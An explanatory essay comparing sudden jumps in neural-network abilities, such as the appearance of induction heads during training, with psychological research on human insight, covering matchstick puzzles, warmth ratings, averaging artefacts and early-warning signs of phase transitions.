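# Sudden jumps in machine ability as analogues of human insight

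## What is insight, and what kinds of jump do machines show?

In psychology, insight is a sudden solution or understanding that comes with a new way of representing the problem, usually after a spell of being stuck. According to Scientific American's *The Brain Science of Elusive ‘Aha! Moments’*, the first to investigate it systematically were Gestalt psychologists, who worked in Germany in the 1910s and studied how the mind interprets patterns. Artificial neural networks, the kind of program behind today's language models, also show abrupt changes. An ability that was absent or nearly absent can appear within a short stretch of training, or between a smaller model and a larger one. Here, *jump* means any abrupt rise in measured performance, whatever its cause. Whether some of these jumps are machine counterparts of human insight is an open question, and the answer depends on what happens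 inside the learner as well as on how its measured performance changes.

A matchstick puzzle gives an example of human insight. The false equation VI = VI + VI is laid out in sticks, and the task is to make it true by moving one stick. People start with the numerals, which is sensible because in ordinary arithmetic the values vary and the signs stay fixed, but no rearrangement of these numerals balances the equation. The solution is to lay the upright stick of the plus sign flat, which turns the plus into a second equals sign: VI = VI = VI. In *Tracing Cognitive Processes in Insight Problem Solving* (Graf, Danek and colleagues, 2023), 34 per cent of 61 people solved this puzzle within five minutes. The others then received the hint "You can change the operators, too", after which another 11 per cent succeeded and more than half still had not found the answer.

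Language models are networks that learn to predict how a text continues. After the words "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", repetition alone suggests "sat on the mat". Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed models through training and found that they start to complete repeated patterns quite abruptly. The change happens between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion words and word-pieces of training text, which for large models is perhaps 1 or 2 per cent of the way through. They compared a model's predictions on the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel before and after the change. Afterwards the model was far better at finishing the name in "The Dursleys", which the paragraph repeats several times, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" had until then preceded "Dursley". This mistake suggests that the model had begun to copy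 earlier patterns, rather than merely improving at everything.

### The marks of insight

Psychologists usually recognise insight by an impasse, a restructuring and a distinctive feeling. *The irreconcilability of insight* (Shupe, 2024) reviews the disputes about all three.

An impasse is the state of being stuck. It can last a moment or years, and it often comes from past success, as when people apply a method that worked on similar-looking problems or think of an object only in its usual role. Shupe cites work by Hans Stuyck and co-authors, who argue that a full impasse accompanies insight less often than psychologists had thought, although a subtler early sense of conflict may still come first.

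Restructuring is a change in how the solver represents the problem, as opposed to a better score with the same representation. The Gestalt psychologists likened it to the Necker cube, a line drawing that seems to flip between two orientations while the lines stay the same. Later researchers have understood it as a shift of attention, a new combination of concepts, or the loosening of an assumption about what the problem allows. Matchstick puzzles fit the last account well. *The modulating role of sources of difficulty in interactive matchstick algebra* divides an equation into three levels: numerals, terms such as III − II, and the whole equation. People bring an assumption to each level, and giving up one at a higher level forces a wider revision of the problem, so restructuring comes in degrees. VI = VI + VI is hard because the solver must give up both the assumption that a plus sign is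 fixed and the assumption that a proper equation can't just repeat the same number.

The change also lasts. Luft, Zioga and colleagues (2017) report in *Relaxing learned constraints through cathodal tDCS on the left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex* that people who have solved one puzzle of the same type, such as III = III + III, solve later ones nearly every time.

The "aha" is a feeling that the solution has arrived all at once, often with surprise, pleasure and confidence. Many researchers treat it as an essential part of insight, and some would define insight by it, but it is an unreliable sign of restructuring. In *Aha! Ratings as Metacognitive Judgments*, Wiley and Miller (2026) gave 377 students four puzzles, two of them matchstick equations. The students reported the first move they considered and later rated how much each solution had felt like an "aha" moment. Ratings were highest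 among people whose first move was already correct. If the feeling marked restructuring, they should have been highest among people who began on the wrong track and recovered. Similarly, Luft and colleagues found that 53.6 per cent of participants reported insight at their first correct solution to the easiest puzzles, where the solver only shifts a stick within a numeral, compared with 62.5 per cent on the plus-sign puzzles, which very few people solved. People also tend to be particularly confident about their insights, including the false ones, according to Scientific American.

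The feeling of insight also makes it hard to compare people with other animals, which are Shupe's subject. Researchers identify insight in people largely from reports of their experience, while researchers who study apes and birds look for behaviour that associative learning seems unable to explain. Shupe concludes that the two groups are studying different phenomena under one name. Suddenness is not enough to show that the phenomena are the same. In 1984 Robert Epstein and colleagues reported that pigeons had solved a problem suddenly, directly and continuously enough to meet the criteria Wolfgang Köhler had drawn from his chimpanzees, yet sceptics, including Epstein, attributed such performances to associative learning. On Shupe's account, a fair comparison needs cases that plausibly exercise the same capacity, judged by criteria that are not "arbitrarily disjunctive", meaning that they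 don't set one standard for people and an unrelated one for everything else. A comparison between people and networks has to meet the same condition.

### How a language model learns

A neural network is a large arrangement of simple arithmetic operations, and its *weights* (or parameters) are the adjustable numbers in it. They start as random values. At each step of training, the training program runs some text through the network, compares the predictions with what actually came next, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The text comes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. For example, "The Dursleys" is four tokens.

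Training reduces an error called the *loss*. For a single token, the loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats, and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.61 nats. The loss on a training graph is an average over many thousands of tokens, so a single skill can change sharply while the average barely moves. The copying jump is large enough to appear as a small bump in the average, but Olsson and colleagues remark that the arrival of arithmetic would be microscopic on such a curve. Researchers therefore also use a narrower *metric*, a rule that turns a model's outputs into a score, such as the share of answers that exactly match the correct one or the probability the model gives to the right answer.

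A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of a model at one point in its training. Researchers use checkpoints to examine what a network could do at each stage, and how it did it. Olsson and colleagues had only about 15 checkpoints for their large models, so they couldn't tell whether a change between two neighbouring checkpoints was quick or slow. A *seed* is the number that fixes the random starting weights and the order of the data. Repeating a run with a new seed helps show which results come from the general set-up and which are accidents of one run. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, reports that abilities generally emerge at similar stages across seeds, though some runs differ substantially.

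Most current language models are transformers, whose characteristic component is the *attention head*. At each token, an attention head draws information from certain earlier tokens and passes it to the rest of the network. A *circuit* is a set of connected parts that together carry out one identifiable computation. The circuit that copies repeated patterns contains an *induction head*, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that whatever followed it then will come next. *Scale* means the size of a model, or the amount of computation and data used to train it.

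### Three horizontal axes

Graphs of machine jumps all show performance on the vertical axis. The meaning of a steep line depends on what is on the horizontal axis, which differs between graphs.

Some graphs plot ability against the size of the model. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, give the example of a test of three-digit addition. A model with 6 billion weights got 1 per cent of the sums right, a model with 13 billion got 8 per cent, and a model with 175 billion got 80 per cent. Results like these led researchers to speak of emergent abilities, which are absent in smaller models, present in larger ones, and not predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. But each point on the graph is a separate model with its own training, so the graph does not show any single model going from failing at addition to succeeding. The largest model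 is also more than thirteen times the size of the next, and the graph contains no information about the sizes in between.

Other graphs, such as the one showing the copying jump, follow a single network through its training. The network's weights change from step to step while its design stays the same, so a steep line means that this network gained an ability over a short stretch of training.

The remaining axis is position within one answer. A language model produces an answer one token at a time, predicting each one from the text so far. Any improvement along this axis is *in-context learning*, which is better prediction from that text without a change to the model's weights. A model that switches to a better approach halfway through writing out its reasoning would show a jump of this sort.

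Olsson and colleagues separate training time from position in the text, which are easy to confuse, by plotting one against the other. Before the copying jump, a model's predictions largely stopped improving after about the 50th token of a text, but after the jump they kept improving well past that point. The model had suddenly become better, during training, at using the earlier text to predict later tokens. Olsson and colleagues measured this gain as the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th, which rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4. In terms of probability, the model went from giving the right token at most about 1.16 times as much probability at the 500th token as at the 50th to giving it about 1.5 times as much.

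Human insight does not fit neatly on any of these axes. The matchstick solver changes within a few minutes, during a single attempt at a puzzle, which resembles a shift in the middle of an answer. But the change persists into later puzzles, which resembles training. A model with fixed weights loses a mid-answer shift once the text is gone. A jump in training lasts, but it stretches over billions of tokens of mixed text, and the network was not stuck on any one problem.

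### Five tests

The tests for comparing a machine jump with insight are based partly on the features of insight and partly on the ways a steep curve can mislead. They leave out felt experience because experiments on these jumps record outputs, losses and internal activity, none of which measures a feeling.

1. *Does one learner undergo the jump?* Insight is an event in the history of a particular solver. A row of models of different sizes may show that large networks can do what small ones cannot, as adults can do what infants cannot, without showing that any network made the change quickly. Only measurements of the same network at successive moments can show that.

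2. *Does it survive a change of metric?* A score that counts only perfect answers gives no credit for near misses, so steady progress can look like a leap. Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all of them, since others appear in continuous measures too. A jump that vanishes under a finer measure leaves nothing for a theory of machine insight to explain.

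3. *Is it preceded by a real delay?* The counterpart of an impasse is a *plateau*, a stretch of training in which the loss or the score hardly changes. For the delay to be real, the network must already be training on the relevant material, and a measure fine enough to register partial progress must stay nearly level. A run of zeros on an all-or-nothing score is not enough. Since psychologists doubt that every human insight follows an impasse, a missing delay weakens the comparison without ending it.

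4. *Does something inside reorganise?* This is the counterpart of restructuring, and most of the comparison rests on it. Krakauer and colleagues argue that even the word "emergence" should be reserved for successful performance together with new, more compact representations inside the network; abruptness is not required. Scores cannot answer the question, because behaviour and internal structure may change at different times. Barez and colleagues describe cases in which the mechanism forms gradually while performance stands still.

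5. *Does that reorganisation cause the jump?* Two changes can coincide because a third produces both. Olsson and colleagues raise this possibility about their own result: perhaps the models learn at that point to combine their layers, and copying is only one of several abilities that follow. Removing a component from the finished model shows that the behaviour depends on it at that checkpoint. It does not show, as Barez and colleagues point out, that the component's formation brought the ability about. For that, an experimenter has to hasten, delay or prevent the formation and see whether the jump moves with it.

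The last test is hard to meet in psychology too. Luft and colleagues came close by passing a weak electric current through the scalp over a frontal brain region that helps apply learned rules. Of the participants who received the current intended to dampen that region, 32 per cent solved a plus-sign puzzle, compared with 5 per cent of those who received the opposite current and 5 per cent of those who received a sham. This result would be expected if loosening a learned assumption helps produce the solution. However, only six people in the first group and one in each of the others solved the puzzle, and the experiment did not observe the restructuring itself.

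## How sudden is human insight when it is measured closely?

The best-known experiments on the suddenness of insight measured how close solvers felt to an answer. That feeling can change suddenly, and so can a solver's representation of the problem, but the two need not change together.

### Ratings of closeness

Metcalfe and Wiebe (1987), in *Intuition in insight and noninsight problem solving*, asked people to rate their "warmth", or how near they felt to a solution, as they worked on problems. Every 15 seconds the experimenter clicked, and the solver put a slash on a 3-centimetre line that ran from cold to hot. Half of the problems were brainteasers of the kind psychologists use to study insight. In one, water lilies double in area every 24 hours and cover a lake in 60 days, and the solver has to work out when they cover half of it. The answer, day 59, is obvious once the solver thinks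 backwards from day 60. The other problems were puzzles that take several steps or, in the second experiment, school algebra, such as factoring x² + 6x + 9.

In the algebra experiment, 39 students gave usable warmth ratings. Over the last minute before a correct answer, the ratings climbed gradually on the algebra problems but rose little on the insight problems. Metcalfe had found similarly flat ratings in an earlier study. On 78 per cent of the insight problems and anagrams that people solved, warmth rose by no more than one point on a ten-point scale before the answer. It rose more steadily before a wrong answer.

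These are differences in tendency, and the two kinds of problem overlap a good deal. Metcalfe and Wiebe compared them with a statistic called gamma, which works on pairs. Take every pair made up of one algebra problem and one insight problem that the same person solved. If warmth rose more for the algebra problem in *a* of the pairs, and more for the insight problem in *b* of them, then

gamma = (*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b*).

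A gamma of 1 would mean that warmth always rose more for algebra, and a gamma of 0 that it rose more for each kind of problem equally often. Metcalfe and Wiebe found an average gamma across students of 0.35 for the rise per unit of time and 0.32 for the total rise. A gamma of 0.35 means that warmth rose more for algebra in about 68 per cent of the pairs and more for the insight problem in the rest. In the experiment with multistep puzzles, which had 19 usable participants, the averages were even lower, at 0.26 and 0.23.

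The choice of problems also made a difference between insight problems and other problems more likely to appear. Metcalfe and Wiebe took their insight problems from earlier literature, conceded that their criterion "was not well defined", and felt free to leave out problems that people in the earlier experiments had described as a grind. They then proposed that psychologists count a problem as an insight problem for a given person if that person's warmth ratings leap suddenly. Insight would then feel sudden by definition, so its suddenness would no longer be a discovery.

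Later experimenters avoided this difficulty by sorting solutions according to how they felt to the solver, instead of sorting the problems in advance. Kizilirmak, Serger and colleagues (2018), in *Feelings-of-Warmth Increase More Abruptly for Verbal Riddles*, found that warmth rose more abruptly before solutions that came with an "aha" than before those that did not. But *Intuitive Feelings of Warmth and Confidence in Insight and Noninsight Problem Solving* (Hedne, Norman and Metcalfe, 2016) reports no such difference when people tried to work out how magic tricks were done. That experiment was a weak test because it allowed at most five ratings per trick, compared with up to 40 per problem in 1987, and the analysis excluded the 70 per cent of trials that had too few ratings.

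### Forced guesses about anagrams

Warmth ratings depend on people noticing their own progress. Smith and Kounios (1996), in *Sudden Insight*, looked for progress that a solver might not notice. They used anagrams, such as rearranging BELAT to make TABLE. If people approach the solution gradually, someone who has not yet finished should still guess better than chance.

The method, speed-accuracy decomposition, comes from *The dynamics of cognition and action* (Meyer, Irwin and colleagues, 1988). It mixes ordinary trials, on which people take the time they need to be accurate, with trials on which a signal interrupts them and they must answer at once. Raw accuracy on the interrupted trials overestimates partial information, because people will have finished some of the problems before the signal came. The analysis uses the ordinary trials to estimate how many they had finished and removes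 these from the score.

A simplified calculation with invented numbers illustrates the method. Suppose a task has two possible answers, so that blind guessing is right half the time. Let *F* be the share of problems that people have finished by the time of the signal, and *g* the accuracy of their guesses on the rest. If finished answers are always right, overall accuracy is

*A* = *F* + (1 − *F*)*g*, so *g* = (*A* − *F*) / (1 − *F*).

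With *F* at 40 per cent and *A* at 70 per cent, *g* is 50 per cent, which is no better than chance. The interrupted solvers did much better than chance overall only because they had finished some of the problems, and their unfinished work on the rest didn't help them. If *A* were 82 per cent, *g* would be 70 per cent, and the unfinished work would have helped somewhat.

In two experiments, Smith and Kounios found little or no partial information. All previous research with the method had found some, so the result is not simply due to the method being unable to detect it. Kounios and Smith suggested in an earlier report, *Speed-accuracy decomposition yields a sudden insight into all-or-none information processing*, that this might be the strongest evidence so far for all-or-none processing. It is stronger evidence than the warmth ratings because it does not rely on introspection. However,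 unlike the matchstick puzzles, an anagram does not require the solver to give up a mistaken assumption about what the task allows, so the result may not apply to that kind of restructuring.

### Signs of a gradual approach

Other experiments suggest that people make progress toward a solution before they are aware of it. One used puzzles in which the solver must find a fourth word that goes with three given words. In an example from Scientific American, "apple" goes with "pine", "crab" and "sauce". Macmillan's *Insightful Solutions Are Really Incremental*, a textbook figure drawn from work by Bowers and colleagues in 1990, describes people who saw both solvable and unsolvable sets of words. Even when they could not find the fourth word, they could reliably tell which sets were solvable. They therefore had some information before they had the answer, though it may have been only a sense that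 the words belonged together.

*Closing the gap* (Danek, Williams and Wiley, 2018) describes a 1994 experiment in which Durso and colleagues tracked how people's understanding of a puzzle changed as they tried to solve it. In the puzzle, a man asks a bartender for a glass of water, the bartender points a shotgun at him, and the man says "Thank you" and leaves. The solution is that the man had hiccups and the fright cured them. People could ask yes-or-no questions for up to two hours, and every ten minutes they rated how closely pairs of words were related. Some pairs, such as "surprise" and "remedy", seem related only to someone who knows the solution. On average, the ratings for these pairs moved gradually from dissimilar to similar as people approached the answer. Durso and colleagues compared insight to dynamite, which explodes suddenly but has "a long fuse".

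The rating task may have helped people reach the solution by giving them a series of hints. Danek and colleagues point out that two-thirds of the pairs included words related to the solution.

*The temporal dynamics of insight problem solving* (Bilalić, Graf and colleagues, 2019) describes a study in which Ellis and colleagues recorded where people looked while they solved anagrams that contained one irrelevant letter. People began to disregard that letter several seconds before they found the word, and the time they spent looking at it fell gradually. The decline was the same whether or not the solution seemed sudden to them.

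Another anagram experiment, by Novick and Sherman, seems to contradict Smith and Kounios directly. People saw a string of letters briefly and had to judge almost at once whether it was solvable. Their judgements were better when they had seen the string for longer. Novick and Sherman concluded that solvers gather relevant information gradually, but Bilalić and colleagues object that the experiment did not measure when people found a solution. If longer viewing allowed people to solve more of the anagrams, their judgements would have improved even without partial information. Speed-accuracy decomposition is designed to remove this possibility.

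### How gradual work can feel sudden

The warmth ratings are compatible with gradual processing if people can report an idea only once it is strong enough to enter awareness. Suppose the right idea gains one unit of strength every second and becomes conscious at 60 units. At 15, 30 and 45 seconds the solver has nothing to report and gives a cold rating. At 60 seconds the solver has the answer. The ratings jump even though the idea grew at a constant rate, much as an all-or-nothing test score can make a machine's steady progress look like a jump. Kizilirmak and colleagues describe a similar theory, in which an intuitive sense of closeness grows slowly until it passes a threshold. Scientific American reports evidence that the solution to a word puzzle can be present unconsciously in the right half of the brain before it emerges as an insight.

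People also need to know what progress would look like. Someone solving an algebra problem can compare the current line with the desired result and feel warmer as the difference shrinks. But if someone solving a matchstick puzzle still thinks only the numerals can move, they have no reason to count a glance at the plus sign as progress.

Metcalfe and Wiebe's experiment provides direct evidence that people know little about their chances of solving insight problems. Before starting, students ranked five problems by how likely they thought they were to solve them. Their rankings predicted their success on algebra problems, with an average gamma of 0.40, but not on insight problems, where the gamma was 0.08 and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The insight problems did differ in difficulty, since a ranking based on how many students solved each one predicted individual success with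 a gamma of 0.77. Students expected to solve 59 per cent of the insight problems but solved 34 per cent. If people can't tell an easy insight problem from a hard one, flat warmth ratings may mean that they are making progress without knowing it.

Stellan Ohlsson, whose theory of insight centres on changes of representation, suggested that the sudden appearance of a complete solution is "an illusion" due to poor introspective access. According to *What about False Insights?* (Danek and Wiley, 2017), he also proposed that how sudden a solution feels depends on how much work remains after the representation has changed. If the solver can picture all the remaining steps at once, the answer seems to arrive complete. If several further steps are needed, it seems less sudden, even though the change of representation may have been just as quick.

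None of this explains away the anagram result. If people notice their progress only once it passes a threshold, warmth ratings would miss gradual progress, but forced guesses might still reveal it. People in Bowers's experiment did use information they could not put into words. Smith and Kounios's results therefore conflict with Bowers's more than Metcalfe's do. Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks cite Bowers and Metcalfe together as evidence that insight involves processes people cannot report. The results may conflict because the tasks differ. Three related words may gradually activate their common associate, whereas a half-sorted anagram may give no clue to the word. No experiment described here tests that explanation.

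### The averaging problem

Another weakness of much of the evidence for gradual change is that it comes from averages over many people. Suppose ten learners all score 0 per cent on a pretest. The first scores 100 per cent from trial 1 onwards, the second from trial 2, and so on up to the tenth. No learner ever scores between 0 and 100, but the group average rises by 10 points a trial. If all ten instead improved by 10 points a trial, the average would be the same.

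| Trial | Ten learners who jump | Ten learners who improve steadily | Average of either group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | one at 100%, nine at 0% | all at 10% | 10% |
| 3 | three at 100%, seven at 0% | all at 30% | 30% |
| 5 | five at 100%, five at 0% | all at 50% | 50% |
| 8 | eight at 100%, two at 0% | all at 80% | 80% |
| 10 | all at 100% | all at 100% | 100% |

For the learners who jump, the average on any trial is the share of them who have jumped by then. Its slope depends on how widely their jumps are spread over time, not on how quickly each one happened. The individual scores do distinguish the groups, since the standard deviation on trial 5 (a measure of how far scores lie from their average) is 50 points among the learners who jump and zero among the others.

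The psychologist William Estes warned in the 1950s, as *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* reports, that an infinite variety of individual curves can produce the same average curve, so averaged data generally cannot show the shape of individual learning. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* applies the warning to tasks in which people have to discover a rule for sorting objects. People may find the rule suddenly but at different times, so the average mixes those who have found it with those who haven't. *Slow or sudden*, a review of research on animal learning, traces the same concern back to the 1930s. It concludes that group averages have hidden how rapidly many animals go from novice to expert. In 2004, Gallistel and colleagues addressed the problem by analysing individual animals' learning curves.

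Averaging can hide sudden jumps in individual learning but cannot create them, because the average never rises faster than the fastest-improving learner. A steep average curve is therefore evidence that at least some individuals improved quickly, while a smooth one is compatible with either gradual or sudden individual improvement. The same holds for a curve averaged over several training runs of a neural network, if each run uses a different seed and jumps at a different step.

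One remedy is to line up the individual records at the moment of change before averaging them. In the example, every learner then scores 0 per cent before the jump and 100 per cent after it, and so does the average. But real scores fluctuate by chance, so lining up the records at the largest rise in each one will exaggerate the step. It is safer to line them up at an event that the researcher measures separately, such as the moment when the solver gives the answer.

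Bilalić and colleagues note that Durso's word ratings and Ellis's eye movements were both averages over people. If each of Durso's solvers had abruptly connected "surprise" with "remedy", but in different ten-minute intervals, the average would still have risen gradually.

### One solver at a time

In 2012 Cushen and Wiley examined individual records of people solving a puzzle that Metcalfe and Wiebe had used, in which moving three circles turns a triangle upside down. People repeatedly rated how important the circles were as they worked. According to Bilalić and colleagues, 68 per cent of the records contained a sudden change and 32 per cent an incremental one. Danek and colleagues add that incremental patterns were more common when people rated only a selection of circles, most of them important. This supports the suspicion that Durso's ratings had acted as hints. The "aha" ratings were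 much the same for both patterns.

Danek and colleagues tried again with magic tricks, and measured the change in representation separately from the "aha" feeling. Thirty students watched each trick three times. After each viewing they rated how important six verbs were to the solution, and at the end they rated the extent to which they had had an "aha" moment. In one trick a wine glass vanishes because the magician has secretly turned it upside down under a cloth, so the key verb was "flipping". The researchers classed a rise in a verb's rating of at least 2 inches on a 5-inch scale between two viewings as sudden, and a smaller, steady rise as incremental. Sudden changes towards the correct solution came with higher "aha" ratings than incremental ones.

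This is evidence that the feeling has some connection with restructuring, but it rests on few cases. Of the 208 correct solutions, only 14 per cent followed a sudden pattern and 10 per cent an incremental one, or roughly 50 solutions in all. In half of the correct solutions, the rating of the right verb stayed flat or fell. Some of those people may have worked out the trick during the first viewing, which the classification would have missed because it ignored the rating they made before that viewing. The instructions also told the students that in an "aha" moment the solution dawns suddenly, so part of the link may be that they applied this definition accurately. And because the students gave only one rating after each viewing, a change that built up over a whole video clip would look the same as an instant one.

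Bilalić and colleagues measured insight more finely by tracking eye movements. An earlier matchstick study by Knoblich and colleagues had found that successful solvers shifted their attention from the numerals to the plus and equals signs only in the last third of their solving time, while unsuccessful solvers kept studying the numerals. But for someone who took five minutes, the last third is 100 seconds, long enough for a gradual change. Bilalić and colleagues instead divided the time into ten equal parts, 30 seconds each for such a solver, and examined individuals as well as the group. On the puzzle VI = VI + VI, solvers often paid increasing attention to the plus sign well before they found the answer. The earlier this began, the less sudden and surprising the solution felt to them. The final step could still have been abrupt, because a solver can attend to the plus sign without yet thinking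 of turning it into an equals sign.

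## Is human insight a phase transition with warning signs?

Insight could involve both gradual preparation and a sudden solution if it is a phase transition, an abrupt change in a system's overall state while an underlying quantity changes smoothly. On this account, a mistaken view of the problem is a stable state that slowly weakens and then suddenly collapses. As it weakens, small disturbances should have larger and longer-lasting effects on it, so the solver's behaviour should change measurably before the insight. Warmth ratings and forced guesses could not test this prediction.

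### How a stable state gives way

*Examining the research methods of early warning signals in clinical psychology* explains such changes with a ball on a landscape that has two hollows. The ball's position is the state of the system, and a deeper hollow is a more stable state. For someone solving a matchstick arithmetic problem, one hollow might be the assumption that only numerals can move, and the other the idea that signs can move too. A passing thought about the plus sign pushes the ball a little way up the side of the first hollow, and then the ball rolls back.

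Now suppose some condition changes smoothly. For example, the solver might trust the numerals a little less with every failed attempt. The first hollow becomes shallower, but the ball stays in it, so little seems to happen. Eventually the hollow flattens out and the ball rolls into the other one. The last small change in the condition is no larger than the ones before it, but it has a far greater effect.

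The ball also rolls back more slowly as the hollow flattens, which makes a warning possible. According to *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, this "critical slowing down" is the basis of most statistical signs that an ecosystem is about to change abruptly.

Let *x* be the ball's distance from the bottom of the hollow. Near the bottom, the pull back is roughly proportional to *x*, so

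d*x*/d*t* = −*rx* + *σξ*(*t*),

where *r* is the recovery rate, *ξ*(*t*) is random noise and *σ* is the strength of the noise. Ecologists and climate researchers derive two warning signs from this equation, as in *Prospects for acoustically monitoring ecosystem tipping points* (2025) and *The influence of data gaps and outliers on resilience indicators* (2025).

One is autocorrelation, or how closely the state resembles its own recent past. After a time *d*, any disturbance has shrunk to a fraction e^(−*rd*) of its original size. The noise that arrived in the meantime is unrelated to it, so

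autocorrelation = e^(−*rd*).

The other is variance, or how widely the state wanders. In each unit of time, noise adds *σ*² to the variance and the pull removes 2*r* times whatever variance there is. The two balance when

variance = *σ*² / (2*r*).

If *r* falls from 1 to 0.1, a disturbance takes 6.9 units of time to halve, instead of 0.69. The autocorrelation at a lag of 1 rises from 0.37 to 0.90, and the variance rises from 0.5*σ*² to 5*σ*².

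A simple equation shows why recovery slows near a tipping point. If d*x*/d*t* = *k* − *x*², with *k* above zero, there is a stable state at √*k* and a point of no return at −√*k*. The recovery rate at the stable state and the distance between the two points both equal 2√*k*, so both fall from 1 to 0.1 as *k* falls from 0.25 to 0.0025. At *k* = 0 the two points meet, and below 0 there is no stable state.

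The name "phase transition" may fit only loosely. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* points out that in physics, critical slowing down is classically a feature of continuous phase transitions, which differ from the abrupt shifts that interest ecologists. Whatever the change is called, the formulas above apply only if the old state loses its stability gradually.

### Signs of a stage change

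In 1992 the psychologists Han van der Maas and Peter Molenaar proposed signs for telling whether children move between stages of development suddenly or gradually. One of their examples was conservation of quantity. Young children often think there is more juice after someone pours it from a wide glass into a narrow one, while older children know that the amount is the same.

The signs come from the cusp model, in which, as *Catastrophe Theory Applied to Neuropsychological Data* explains, gradual changes in two control factors can produce a leap between two states. Its simplest equation is

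d*x*/d*t* = *a* + *bx* − *x*³.

The factor *a* pushes *x* towards one state or the other, and *b* determines whether there are two states. When *b* is 3, *x* has two stable states as long as *a* is between −2 and 2. If *a* rises slowly, *x* stays in the lower state until *a* reaches 2, and then jumps from −1 to 2. If *a* then falls, *x* stays in the upper state until *a* reaches −2. When *b* is zero or negative, *x* has only one stable state and moves smoothly as *a* changes.

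| Sign | What a researcher would look for |
|---|---|
| Sudden jump | Performance leaps from one level to another |
| Bimodality | Scores fall into two clusters |
| Inaccessibility | Intermediate states are unstable, so hardly anyone stays in one |
| Hysteresis | The jump up and the jump back happen at different values of the condition |
| Divergence | Learners who start out almost alike end up in different states |
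| Divergence of linear response | A small disturbance has an unusually large effect near the jump |
| Critical slowing down | Recovery from a disturbance takes longer near the jump |
| Anomalous variance | Behaviour varies more than usual near the jump |

Some of these signs would also appear if people learned in an all-or-none way. Someone who guesses until they discover a rule, and then gets everything right, makes a sudden jump. The scores of a group of such people form two clusters, even if nothing weakened before the discovery.

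Hysteresis is more informative, but it is hard to test for in insight. A solver who has learned that plus signs can move will still know it on the next puzzle, but ordinary memory can explain that. A proper test would reverse the condition that caused the change and see when the old behaviour returned. The experiments on insight neither identified nor reversed such a condition. *Anticipating the direction of symptom progression using critical slowing down* describes a similar problem in mental health research. Bimodality and hysteresis can give indirect evidence that a change is the kind preceded by slowing, but most applied studies cannot confirm this, so it is uncertain whether slowing should occur.

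### Shortcuts in gear problems

Damian Stephen and James Dixon argued in *The Self-Organization of Insight* (2008) that insight is the spontaneous formation of a new structure, much as order can arise in a physical system without a plan. They and their co-workers looked for signs of this in people solving problems about gears. Each problem shows a still picture of interlocking gears, and the solver has to predict which way the last gear will turn if the first turns clockwise.

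Most people begin by tracing the push from each gear to the next. Many then notice that neighbouring gears turn in opposite directions. Some discover a further shortcut, counting the gears in the chain. The last gear turns the same way as the first if the number is odd, and the opposite way if it is even.

In one experiment, 33 students attempted 32 problems each while thinking aloud, and 22 of them discovered the odd-even rule. The median discovery came on the 20th problem. A camera recorded the direction of the students' gaze 60 times a second. The researchers looked for runs in which the pattern of eye movements closely repeated an earlier pattern, and then measured how much the runs varied in length. Their measure was entropy,

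entropy = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ is the share of runs with length *i*. If all runs have the same length, the entropy is 0. If they have three equally common lengths, it is 1.58 bits. Higher entropy means more disorderly movement.

Over the six problems before a discovery, entropy rose and then fell more steeply than it did before other problems. A second measure, of how far slow fluctuations in gaze outweigh fast ones, also rose and fell, but only among students who discovered the rule. The students' speed, accuracy and number of glances did not predict the discovery. According to *The nonlinearity of pupil diameter fluctuations in an insight task*, this research has generally found that entropy peaks and slow fluctuations strongly predominate just before people find a new solution.

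Two companion experiments examined the earlier discovery that neighbouring gears turn in opposite directions, and entropy again rose and fell beforehand. In the second, the researchers also made the task's surroundings less predictable, and people discovered the pattern sooner. This evidence is important because it comes from an intervention. If the old state is weak, disturbing it should bring on the change earlier. However, the disruption may also have made tracing more annoying, giving people an ordinary reason to look for another method.

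The gear problems are not a typical case of insight. Students solved 84 per cent of them before discovering the odd-even rule, so they were finding a quicker method rather than escaping from an impasse. The statistical evidence for the sharper rise and fall in entropy is also modest, with a test statistic of 4.99 against the 3.84 conventionally required for significance.

Entropy fell before the discovery, but according to the formulas for slowing recovery, variance and autocorrelation should keep rising until the old state gives way. Stephen, Dixon and their co-workers explain the fall as the new structure settling into place. If so, the transition began before the students put the rule into words, and part of the supposed warning came after it had started.

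### Mathematicians at the blackboard

Tabatabaeian, O'bi and colleagues (2025), in *An information-theoretic foreshadowing of mathematicians' sudden insights*, looked for warning signs in much harder work. They filmed six mathematicians as each tried to prove two statements from the Putnam competition, where the median score in most years is 0 or 1 out of 120. One statement was that any twelve numbers between 1 and 12 include three that are the side lengths of an acute triangle.

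One observer noted each time a mathematician shifted attention to an equation, diagram or other inscription on the board by writing, pointing, looking or erasing. A second observer marked spoken insights, such as "Oh I see!" The recordings contain 4,653 shifts of attention over 14 sessions, including a pilot. The main analysis leaves out the pilot and covers 24 insights in 12 sessions totaling just over four hours.

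Since a sequence of inscriptions has no variance in the ordinary sense, Tabatabaeian and colleagues measured how unpredictable each shift was. They calculated its *surprisal*,

*h* = −log₂ *P*,

where *P* is the probability of the shift given the mathematician's behaviour over the previous 60 seconds. A shift with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a shift with a probability of one eighth has a surprisal of 3 bits. For example, one mathematician had drawn a line to represent a range of numbers. She usually moved from it to a nearby list of numbers, and these shifts had an average surprisal of 1.2. About 30 seconds before an insight, she moved instead to a triangle on the other side of the board, a shift with a surprisal of 3.16.

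Average surprisal was 1.23 just before an insight and 1.25 just after it, compared with 1.07 at other times. It began to rise more than two minutes before the spoken insight, peaked after it, and then fell steeply. To test whether this was chance, Tabatabaeian and colleagues shuffled the order of the inscriptions within each session 500 times. The rise before insights was larger than expected from the shuffled records (*P* = 0.03).

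The effect is small for any one shift. A surprisal of 1.07 corresponds to a probability of 0.48, and 1.23 to 0.43. Even the mathematician's habitual move from the line to the list had an average surprisal close to the pre-insight figure. An observer would therefore need to see many shifts to notice the difference.

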